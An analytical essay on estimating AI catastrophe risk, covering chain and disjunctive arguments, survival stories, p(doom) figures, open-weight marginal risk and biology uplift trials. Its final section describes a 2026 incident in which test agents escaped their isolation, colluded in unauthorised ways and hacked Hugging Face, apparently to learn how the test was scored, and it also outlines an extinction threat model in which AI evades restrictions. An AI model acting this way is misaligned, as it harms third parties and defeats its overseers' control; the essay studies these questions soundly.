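In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, as *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, objected that Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass each stage *given that he had passed the earlier ones*. Yudkowsky called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

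Suppose, for example, that Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of passing any one stage, considered on its own, is 50%. But once he passes the first stage, he is probably strong, so his chance at the second is 82%. If he keeps passing, his chance rises to 89% at the third stage and about 90% after that. His chance of passing all six stages is 27%, compared with less than 2% for a candidate whose chance is 50% at each stage regardless of earlier results.

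Trump's win doesn't prove that Silver's number was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The objection would have been just as good if Trump had lost.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave three reasons to think the method's answers are too low.

Soares's first reason was that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they assign about 50% to each step, the final probability is 1 in 8 (12.5%) after three steps and 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) after six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

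Carlsmith also gave a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. This is not a good answer to Soares, because Carlsmith did not make the two sets of estimates separately. He tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Avoiding extreme probabilities for the steps can also make the final probability too high. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith imagined a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Someone who gave each of these events 10% would get one in a thousand, which is absurdly high. Avoiding extremes makes the result too low when the steps are nearly certain and too high when they are very unlikely.

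The second reason was that the steps are correlated. If the first few stages someone predicted have happened, that person probably understood something important, and the later stages deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested making whatever connects the steps a separate premise. In Silver's case, that premise would be that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, it might be that systems improve very quickly, or that governments are bad at responding to danger. Carlsmith had also been thinking about changing his figure for premise 5, because a world where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may well be one where people are about to lose control entirely. But he saw little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and when powerful AI arrives.

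Soares's third reason was that the argument leaves out other routes to the same disaster. For example, someone might unintentionally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepted that this made his total a lower bound, but he doubted that the missing routes accounted for more than half of the risk.

Soares also made his own estimates, getting 77% with three premises and 69% with six. If that difference is typical, the number of steps has a small effect, far too small to explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares said that such a gap implied real disagreement about AI. For example, Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, while Soares gave 95%. A critic who only cites the "multiple-stage fallacy" has not shown which of them is right.

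It would also be a mistake to stop dividing arguments into steps. In the same forum thread, Carlsmith pointed out that when a claim isn't divided, readers can miss how many things have to go wrong for it to be true. "AI will destroy us by 2070" sounds like one event, but it requires that somebody build the systems, nobody make them safe, and nobody stop them afterwards.

There is also no single correct way to divide the argument into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument with a somewhat different list of claims. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Adding this to Carlsmith's list as a seventh premise would lower his total if he kept his other figures the same. But a system that plans to gain power probably has this knowledge already, so the new premise's probability given the earlier ones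 should be close to 100%, and the total should hardly change. Any chain can be checked this way, because splitting a step in two should barely change the total.

### Several routes to the same harm

If a disaster can happen in any of several ways, its probability is higher than that of any one of them. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to disaster. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 14%. Adding the three chances gives 15%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two routes both lead to disaster.

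So refuting one chain argument may not reduce the total risk very much. If a critic shows that one of the three routes is impossible, the probability falls from 14% to just under 10%.

But it is easy to exaggerate a risk by listing many routes to it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, another forum post, describes this as the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. A writer who lists twenty independent routes and gives each a modest-looking 5% gets a 64% chance of disaster. Because people avoid extreme values, they may give 5% to a route when 0.01% would be more accurate.

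The routes may also share a step. A man who wants to cause an outbreak could get help from published weights, from weights stolen from another company, or from a private model that he tricks into answering. In all three cases, he still has to grow and spread the pathogen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is willing and able to do that, and that each source of help would then have an independent 50% chance of giving him what he needs. Each route has a 5% probability, as before. The probability that at least one succeeds is 8.75%, and adding more sources could never raise it above 10%. If the hard part comes after getting help, a list of ways to get help is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

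Opponents of AI laws can make the same mistake. They may say that a law would drive companies abroad, slow research and discourage investors, and that any one of these would give the lead to a rival country. But all three depend on the law being expensive to follow, so if it turns out to be cheap, none of them would happen.

### Starting from survival

Carlsmith's argument lists the things that have to go wrong, but Soares pointed out that one could equally list the things that have to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and are good at it. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers, which weren't his own estimates, to show that a cautious-looking calculation can also make survival seem unlikely.

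Carlsmith replied that the example depends on a hidden premise that humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years, or with a mediocre research culture if the problem is easy. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and 40% likely when at least one is missing, the total probability of survival rises from 22.5% to about 54%.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) gives a more detailed version of the idea of starting from survival. It begins with an argument that has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

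- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds such systems. The difficulty is that AI keeps improving and attracts enormous amounts of money and talent.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. This would require agreement across the whole world, although each country would gain by carrying on.
- Alignment: the systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us. But AI systems may compete with people for resources, and may resist our plans to control them.
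- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable this has to be.

The authors compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. They argue that anyone confident of survival should have to say which slice will stop the disaster. Most discussions ask the pessimist to defend a speculative story about destruction, but the optimist also relies on a story about survival that may be just as speculative.

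The choice of default matters most for someone who has no idea about the answers. Suppose that person answers "50%" to every question in three arguments, knowing equally little about each. On Carlsmith's six premises, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. With four layers in the Swiss cheese model, each with a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail, it is 6.25%. With Soares's three requirements for survival, it is 87.5%.

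*AI Survival Stories* therefore changes the burden of proof more than it changes the arithmetic. Disaster still needs four failures in a row, so the product of their probabilities can be small. The paper argues that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. That partly depends on what counts as significant. If each slice has a 69% chance of holding after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is below 1%. Many optimists would find 69% reasonable, though it is high for the later slices. If researchers have built extremely powerful systems, nobody has banned them, and the systems' goals are hostile, a 69% chance that oversight holds seems a lot to expect.

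The resulting figures also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's. His cover the period up to 2070, while those of Cappelen and colleagues cover the next few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a future in which AI systems hold political power and leave people free in their private lives, though Carlsmith probably would.

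Several philosophers published responses. Rory Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* (2025) that the paper never substantiates the claim that powerful AI systems would get into a destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that conflicting goals needn't end in destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and mostly don't destroy each other. But countries keep the peace partly because they can hurt each other, and people may be unable to hurt a much more powerful AI system. Cappelen and colleagues also say that they only meant to lower the estimated probability that alignment succeeds, and never claimed to prove that it would fail.

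As they describe it, Leonard Dung's response is that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, AI systems with good intentions might restrain the ones without. If the list omits some ways to survive, the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. They accept this in principle but doubt that it matters much. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and the friend will rarely stay away for any other reason. The comparison is not very convincing, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside machines more powerful than itself.

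Dung suggests using the two methods together, because a list of steps to disaster can miss other routes to it, and a list of survival stories can leave out ways that people might survive. If the estimates used in both methods were accurate, the true probability would lie between the two results.

Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, raises a problem for the upper bound. She finds it useful that Cappelen and colleagues reverse the usual starting point by assuming destruction and then looking for ways out, but she doubts that all the ways out lead to safety. Using Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, she argues that a technical plateau might prevent a sudden takeover while existing AI systems went on making banks, governments and armies more fragile. In that case, the plateau isn't a survival story, and the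 method could underestimate the risk. Cappelen and colleagues answer that systems capable of causing extinction, even over hundreds of years, would count as extremely powerful, so humanity would not have reached a plateau. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau harder to reach than it first appeared, so anyone using the model should assign a plateau a lower probability.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

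All these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound, meaning that its theory, model and calculations are good enough for the question.

Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other:

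P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the product rule, P(X and A) is P(X | A) × P(A), and the other term splits in the same way. This gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk report usually provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. In the paper's example, a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe from flawed reasoning alone. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

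An error rate of one in a thousand is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals examined papers as closely as the top journals do, they would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where an error can kill a patient, studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two teams' software used different units.

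Their main example was the fear that particle colliders might create something that destroys the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference on catastrophic risks, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that low. Such a figure may be what the physics implies, but our estimate of the risk should depend almost entirely on how likely it is that the physics is wrong or that someone has misapplied it.

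The same applies to reassurances about AI models. Suppose a developer's tests find no dangerous biological skills, and the developer concludes that the model has a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to a major outbreak. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the tests were misleading, perhaps because the model recognised them as tests, and that if they were, the chance of an outbreak is 1%. The corrected risk is then about one in 2,000, fifty times the developer's figure. Checking the tests would do more to reduce it than running them again.

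It helps to ask separately about the theory, the model and the calculations. In this example, the theory is that people who get good answers to biology questions become better at making weapons. The model is that this set of questions represents the skills that matter. The calculation is the scoring. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 95% and the scoring 99.9%, then multiplying these, as for any other chain, gives a 94% chance that all three are adequate.

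The formula also limits how much confidence a warning can justify. Suppose someone argues that building superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction with 95% probability. If you think there is an even chance that the argument is sound, and that the risk would be 5% if it weren't, your estimate should be 50%. If you give the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, your estimate should be 14%. That is still a high risk, but it would be wrong to keep quoting 95%. The same reduction applies to an argument that a law would almost certainly ruin a country's AI industry.

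A small chance of error makes little difference to moderate estimates. Ord and colleagues suggest it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. Carlsmith's 5% is moderate, but his argument concerns technology that didn't exist when he wrote, so the chance that it contains an important flaw is much larger than one in a thousand. Accounting for that chance could raise or lower his estimate a good deal.

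P(X | not A) is the hardest number to estimate because it covers catastrophes that happen for reasons outside the argument. It is also easy to forget. Critics who refute a warning often treat it as zero, which commits the argument from fallacy.

A second safety argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two tests of the same model aren't independent if the model can recognise both as tests.

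### Should policy rest on these numbers?

People in AI often call someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25%.

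Such differences can persist even after careful discussion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, spent months debating threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had read each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates.

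The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude, in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and the record of earlier impacts. For AI extinction we have no past cases and no established theory, so only personal judgement is left. We also can't find out whose judgement is good, because nobody can build up a record of predicting human extinction the way a weather forecaster does with daily forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

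*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either, and had to rely on their judgement. Risk managers often work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert opinion. They have nothing better to use when a decision has to be made, and they can't avoid the decision, because doing nothing is also one of the options.

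That is true, but the comparison has limits. The *Challenger* engineers knew a lot about the parts they were worried about, and other engineers could examine their evidence. The same can be true of some steps in an argument about publishing weights, such as whether users can remove the safeguards. It is much less true of the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

Carlsmith defends his numbers more modestly. He thinks they communicate better than phrases like "significant risk" and help people disagree productively. His exchange with Soares supports this. If they had both written "significant", readers might never have learned that one meant 5% and the other 77%, or which premises they disagreed about. Readers can't compare most published p(doom) figures premise by premise. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the risk into four components and reports that no one appears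 to have asked experts to estimate them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single p(doom) figure should not decide a policy, especially when a different expert would have given one a thousand times smaller. But their recommendation doesn't avoid probabilities completely. Some proposals, such as a long halt to AI development, would be justified only if the risk were substantial, and a government that rejects them is acting as if the risk is not substantial. The government can still ask whether its decision would change if the risk were 3% rather than 0.4%, or 20% rather than 3%. If it wouldn't, the disagreement among experts doesn't matter for that decision.

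Where it would, legislators and developers should ask for a probability for each step, starting with the steps that can be checked soon. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that users will strip a new model's safeguards within a month, we can check the outcome at the end of that month. After twenty such forecasts, we would have some evidence of how far to trust that person on the steps that nobody can check yet.

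## What evidence should each step rest on?

A forecaster who gives a step an 80% chance should be able to cite evidence for that figure, and the right kind of evidence depends on the step. In the argument against publishing a model's weights, researchers can test whether users could remove the safeguards by trying to remove them. It is harder to test whether the model gives ill-intentioned people help they could not get otherwise, because that requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. Researchers cannot run experiments to test the last steps, from help to an outbreak and from an outbreak to mass death.

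### Marginal risk

A critic of a release may publish a transcript in which the model accurately describes a dangerous disease. The transcript alone doesn't show that the release adds risk, because an encyclopedia may contain the same description. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The US government's 2024 report on open weights used much the same standard. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of any particular misuse into six parts.

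1. Threat identification: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone novice and a government laboratory would use a model differently.
2. Existing risk: find out how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences: list what already limits the harm. Spam filters, for example, catch many fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them.
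4. Evidence of marginal risk: show that open-weight models add to the harm, or that they get past the defences.
5. Ease of defending against the new risk: ask how defences could adapt, including with the help of AI.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the assessment takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues used this list to check seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They add that a study with an incomplete analysis may still be right, but it can't establish by itself that open weights increase the risk.

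Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They concluded that open-weight image models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, and that defences would be hard to build. The existing risk was high, since people had used Photoshop for this for years and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 such images of women. But users could adjust open-weight models to depict a specific person, and once someone shared the adjusted version, others needed little skill to use it. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding security flaws in software automatically. Attackers and defenders had both used automatic tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open-weight model.

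Kapoor and colleagues made their judgement about security flaws in early 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. AI systems have since become much better at attacking computers. Because the researchers wrote down their assumption, readers can see which part of the assessment to redo.

The framework isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it doesn't include a way to weigh the added risk against the benefits. It also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over.

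Opponents of a law should have to meet the same standard. If they say compulsory safety testing would cripple a country's AI companies, the relevant cost is what the law would add to the cost of the testing those companies already do. That might be small for the 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### When small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that every model can pass while the total risk grows large. If each of twenty open-weight models makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, the attacker ends up almost seven times as likely to succeed (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

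Two developers about to publish similar models can also each justify release by using the other's model as the baseline. Both will then find a marginal risk of about zero, even though neither model is available yet.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single release. When nineteen models are already in circulation, withholding the twentieth prevents only the risk it would add. But a government writing a rule for all releases should look at the total risk, because its decision covers the whole series. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this, since they say an assessor can use baselines other than the present situation, including hypothetical ones. If the baseline is a fixed date, someone other than the developer should choose it.

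### Does AI help novices cause biological harm?

A novice who wanted to cause an outbreak might need help with finding information, planning and laboratory work. Researchers have measured the gain from AI, which they call uplift, separately for each, and the results differ a good deal.

The best-known early experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it used chatbots from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios and had seven weeks to write a plan for an attack. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot.

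Experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), once for its biology and once for its practical organisation. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, because an attack fails if either half is unworkable. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 therefore got 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5.

Plans written with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for the others. If chatbots made no difference, a gap of at least 0.22 points would appear by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans reached the part of the scale labelled satisfactory. A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. An additional team, experienced with chatbots, got the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this mostly to careful reading of scientific papers. Fewer experts scored that team's plan, and those experts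 skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the chatbots of the time. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, replied that the study was not conclusive. A study with so few teams can easily miss a real difference, and a study of plans doesn't show whether anyone could carry them out. He had similar doubts about an experiment in which OpenAI asked people to find information and reported that GPT-4 gave them "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI's analysts had applied a correction that made statistical significance harder to reach. Without it, the result would have been significant.

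More recent chatbots clearly help novices answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little experience of biology hard problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use several frontier models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have influenced how they worked.

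*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The chatbots were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represented parts of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a chatbot.

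Hong and colleagues announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the chatbots seemed to help with parts of the work. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller stages, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

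Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with only the internet, this estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with a chatbot, though the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had planned.

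These results suggest splitting the third step of the argument against publishing weights into two claims. There is good evidence that a chatbot would give the man more accurate answers than he could find by himself, but much weaker evidence that those answers would make him succeed in a laboratory. The trial also gave people a working laboratory and paid them to come, so we can't infer from it how many novices would start such a project at home, or whether a chatbot would encourage more of them to try.

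### What the trial can't show about later models

The finding that 2025 chatbots gave novices little help applies to 2026 models only if we assume the newer models are no more useful to novices. Whether to believe that depends on why the 2025 chatbots helped so little.

One possible reason is tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice and can't easily put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how to do something with your hands. If tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, improving a chatbot's written answers won't remove it.

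In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the chatbots and found another reason, which was that the chatbots frequently gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give correct advice more often. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% is already out of date.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. His case suggests that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, although chemistry may be a poor guide to biology. But if he managed without a chatbot, people can already do more unaided than we might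 have thought, and a chatbot could add less risk.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case, because users will become more skilled and the tools built around the models will improve. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Critics of a developer therefore can't assume that a new trial would show a large effect, but the developer can't cite the 2025 trial as proof that its latest model is harmless either.

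### When is "no evidence of harm" evidence of safety?

After a trial like this one, a developer might say that there is no evidence that chatbots help novices make weapons. An argument from ignorance is one that treats a claim as false because nobody has shown it to be true, or as true because nobody has shown it to be false. Textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, but some such arguments are good. If a railway timetable shows no train at four o'clock, there probably isn't one, because the timetable would list it. But a stranger on the platform not having heard of one is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

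Hahn and Oaksford, two of the psychologists behind the cannabis example, explain the difference using Bayes' theorem, which is a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. On their account, the strength of an argument from ignorance depends on how likely the claim was to begin with, and on how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim was true. The second quantity is the sensitivity of the search. Let p be the probability of harm before the test, s the test's sensitivity, and f the chance that the test finds harm where there is none. If the test finds nothing, then

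P(harm | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Hong and colleagues published the numbers needed to apply this to their trial. Because so few people completed the core sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Suppose that before the trial, someone thought it equally likely that chatbots double the odds and that they make no difference, so p is 0.5. The usual threshold for statistical significance makes f about 0.05. After the trial finds no significant difference, the probability of a doubling is

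0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40%

So the result should have lowered this person's estimate from 50% to 40%, a small change for such a large trial. The researchers had aimed for a sensitivity of 90%, expecting many more people to finish. With that sensitivity, the same result would have lowered the estimate to about 10%. The trial was more sensitive to a tripling of the odds, at 73%, so someone who began with a 50% estimate for a tripling should now be at about 22%.

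This calculation uses only the fact that the difference wasn't significant. The people without chatbots did slightly better, which is a little more evidence against a large benefit.

If nobody has looked for a harm, or if they looked in the wrong place or period, the sensitivity is zero and the probability doesn't change. Mouton and colleagues report that a database of terrorism lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 attacks over about fifty years, and that the median death toll of the biological attacks was zero. This is good evidence that such attacks were rare and difficult during those years. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who have a capable AI model, because hardly any attackers had one at the time.

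Arguments from ignorance can also support restriction. "Nobody has shown that this model is safe" may be true of a harmless model that nobody has tested properly, just as "nobody has shown that this law won't drive companies abroad" may be true of a harmless law.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers sometimes explain extra safeguards by saying they cannot rule out that a model has some dangerous capability. No test is perfect, so they could truthfully say this about almost any model. To learn anything from the statement, we need to know how often the developer would make it about a harmless model.

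Suppose that 20% of models like this one are dangerous. One developer has good tests, which rule out danger for 80% of harmless models and wrongly do so for 10% of dangerous ones. If this developer says it cannot rule out danger, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to 53%. Another developer has poor tests, which rule out danger for only 10% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones. If it makes the same statement, the probability rises only to 21%.

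The statement can mean that the model did worryingly well on good tests, or that the tests couldn't have settled the question. Readers should ask what result would have ruled out the danger, and whether any earlier model achieved it. Extra safeguards may be sensible in both cases, if their burden is small enough and the harm severe enough, but only the first case gives us much new evidence of danger.

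### Harms that have never happened

Nobody could test directly whether AI would cause human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether theory could take the place of experiments. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, and they take no position on whether it is true. The argument for it has four parts:

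- People can't specify exactly what they want.
- A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to use up or dismantle its surroundings, because almost everything in them is a resource.
- If this goes far enough, people die, because they depend on the same surroundings.
- A sufficiently powerful system can get around any restrictions, for example by persuading people to act for it or by making copies of itself.

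A simulation or mathematical model can test the extinction argument only if it includes the features that the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to the argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which nobody could check with a diagram in which the Moon stands still. A simulation for the extinction argument would need people whose wishes are hard to define, surroundings that the AI system can take apart, the possibility that everyone dies, and some way for the system to get around restrictions. With all of these included, the simulation may be too complicated for anyone to work out what an extremely powerful system would do. Experiments on real systems would avoid this problem, but they might require building more and more powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the argument is right. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods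 might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

If we couldn't see the danger even if it existed, then not seeing it is evidence of neither safety nor danger, so anyone who warns of extinction still has to give reasons.

Some sceptics prefer to focus on harms we can already see. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, separates observable risks, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power, from speculative ones, such as superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" by repeatedly improving itself. El Louadi argues that we should become more sceptical that AI will cause an existential catastrophe soon, because nobody has observed such an explosion in the sixty years since.

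This is an argument from ignorance. For most of those sixty years, we would almost certainly have seen no intelligence explosion even if Good's hypothesis were true. The hypothesis doesn't predict one in 1975, because no machine at the time could design a better machine. The last few years are more relevant, and the evidence has changed since El Louadi wrote. In September 2026, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. People still supervised the work, so this is a long way from an intelligence explosion. We would expect to see something like this before an intelligence explosion, but we might also see it if progress were about to level off.

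Classifying whole risks as observable or speculative also hides differences between their steps. El Louadi counts job losses as observable, but his figure for their current impact, over 300 million jobs "at risk", is a prediction about what employers will do. The end of the argument about losing control of AI is speculative, but we can observe some of its early steps now.

An argument about extinction can be at least partly falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. A chain argument usually predicts precursor events, which are smaller events that should happen on the way to the catastrophe. The argument becomes more credible if these events happen and less credible if they keep failing to happen when they should.

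The person making the argument has to accept in advance that the evidence could count for or against it. If someone says that an AI system that breaks its rules is dangerous, and that one that obeys them is only hiding its intentions, then no behaviour could count against the claim of danger, so no behaviour can support it either. By the rules of probability, if seeing a system break its rules would raise our estimate of the danger, not seeing this must lower the estimate at least a little.

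### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, could attack computer systems. During the test, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, as it explained in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

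METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The incident confirms that agents pursuing a goal will sometimes get around the limits people have set for them, which is one step in many arguments about losing control of AI. Kovarik and colleagues' argument depends on a much stronger version of that step, in which no restriction holds. The later steps remain untested.

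| Step in the argument | What the incident adds |
|---|---|
| Agents get around the limits people set | Confirmed in one test, for agents whose task was hacking |
| Agents cooperate in ways nobody authorised | Confirmed, with hundreds of agents |
| Agents seek lasting power or resources | Little support, given METR's finding on motive |
| Agents cause damage on a very large scale | Untested |
| People are unable to stop them | Untested: OpenAI took a week after the attack to identify its agents, then moved to contain them |
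| Humanity permanently loses control | Untested |

METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That is serious, but we wouldn't conclude from it that the AI wants to seize power.

People who worry about extinction can reply that their argument doesn't require AI systems to want power for its own sake. Carlsmith, for example, worries about systems that would seek power because it helps them achieve other goals, and a high test score could be one of those goals. This is a fair reply, and the incident is some evidence that agents will do harmful things to achieve a goal. But to show power-seeking, the agents would have had to acquire much more access or many more resources than their immediate goal required, and METR's finding suggests a narrower purpose. The agents had also been told to attack computers,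 so attacking the wrong one departed less from their task than it would have for agents doing a company's accounts.

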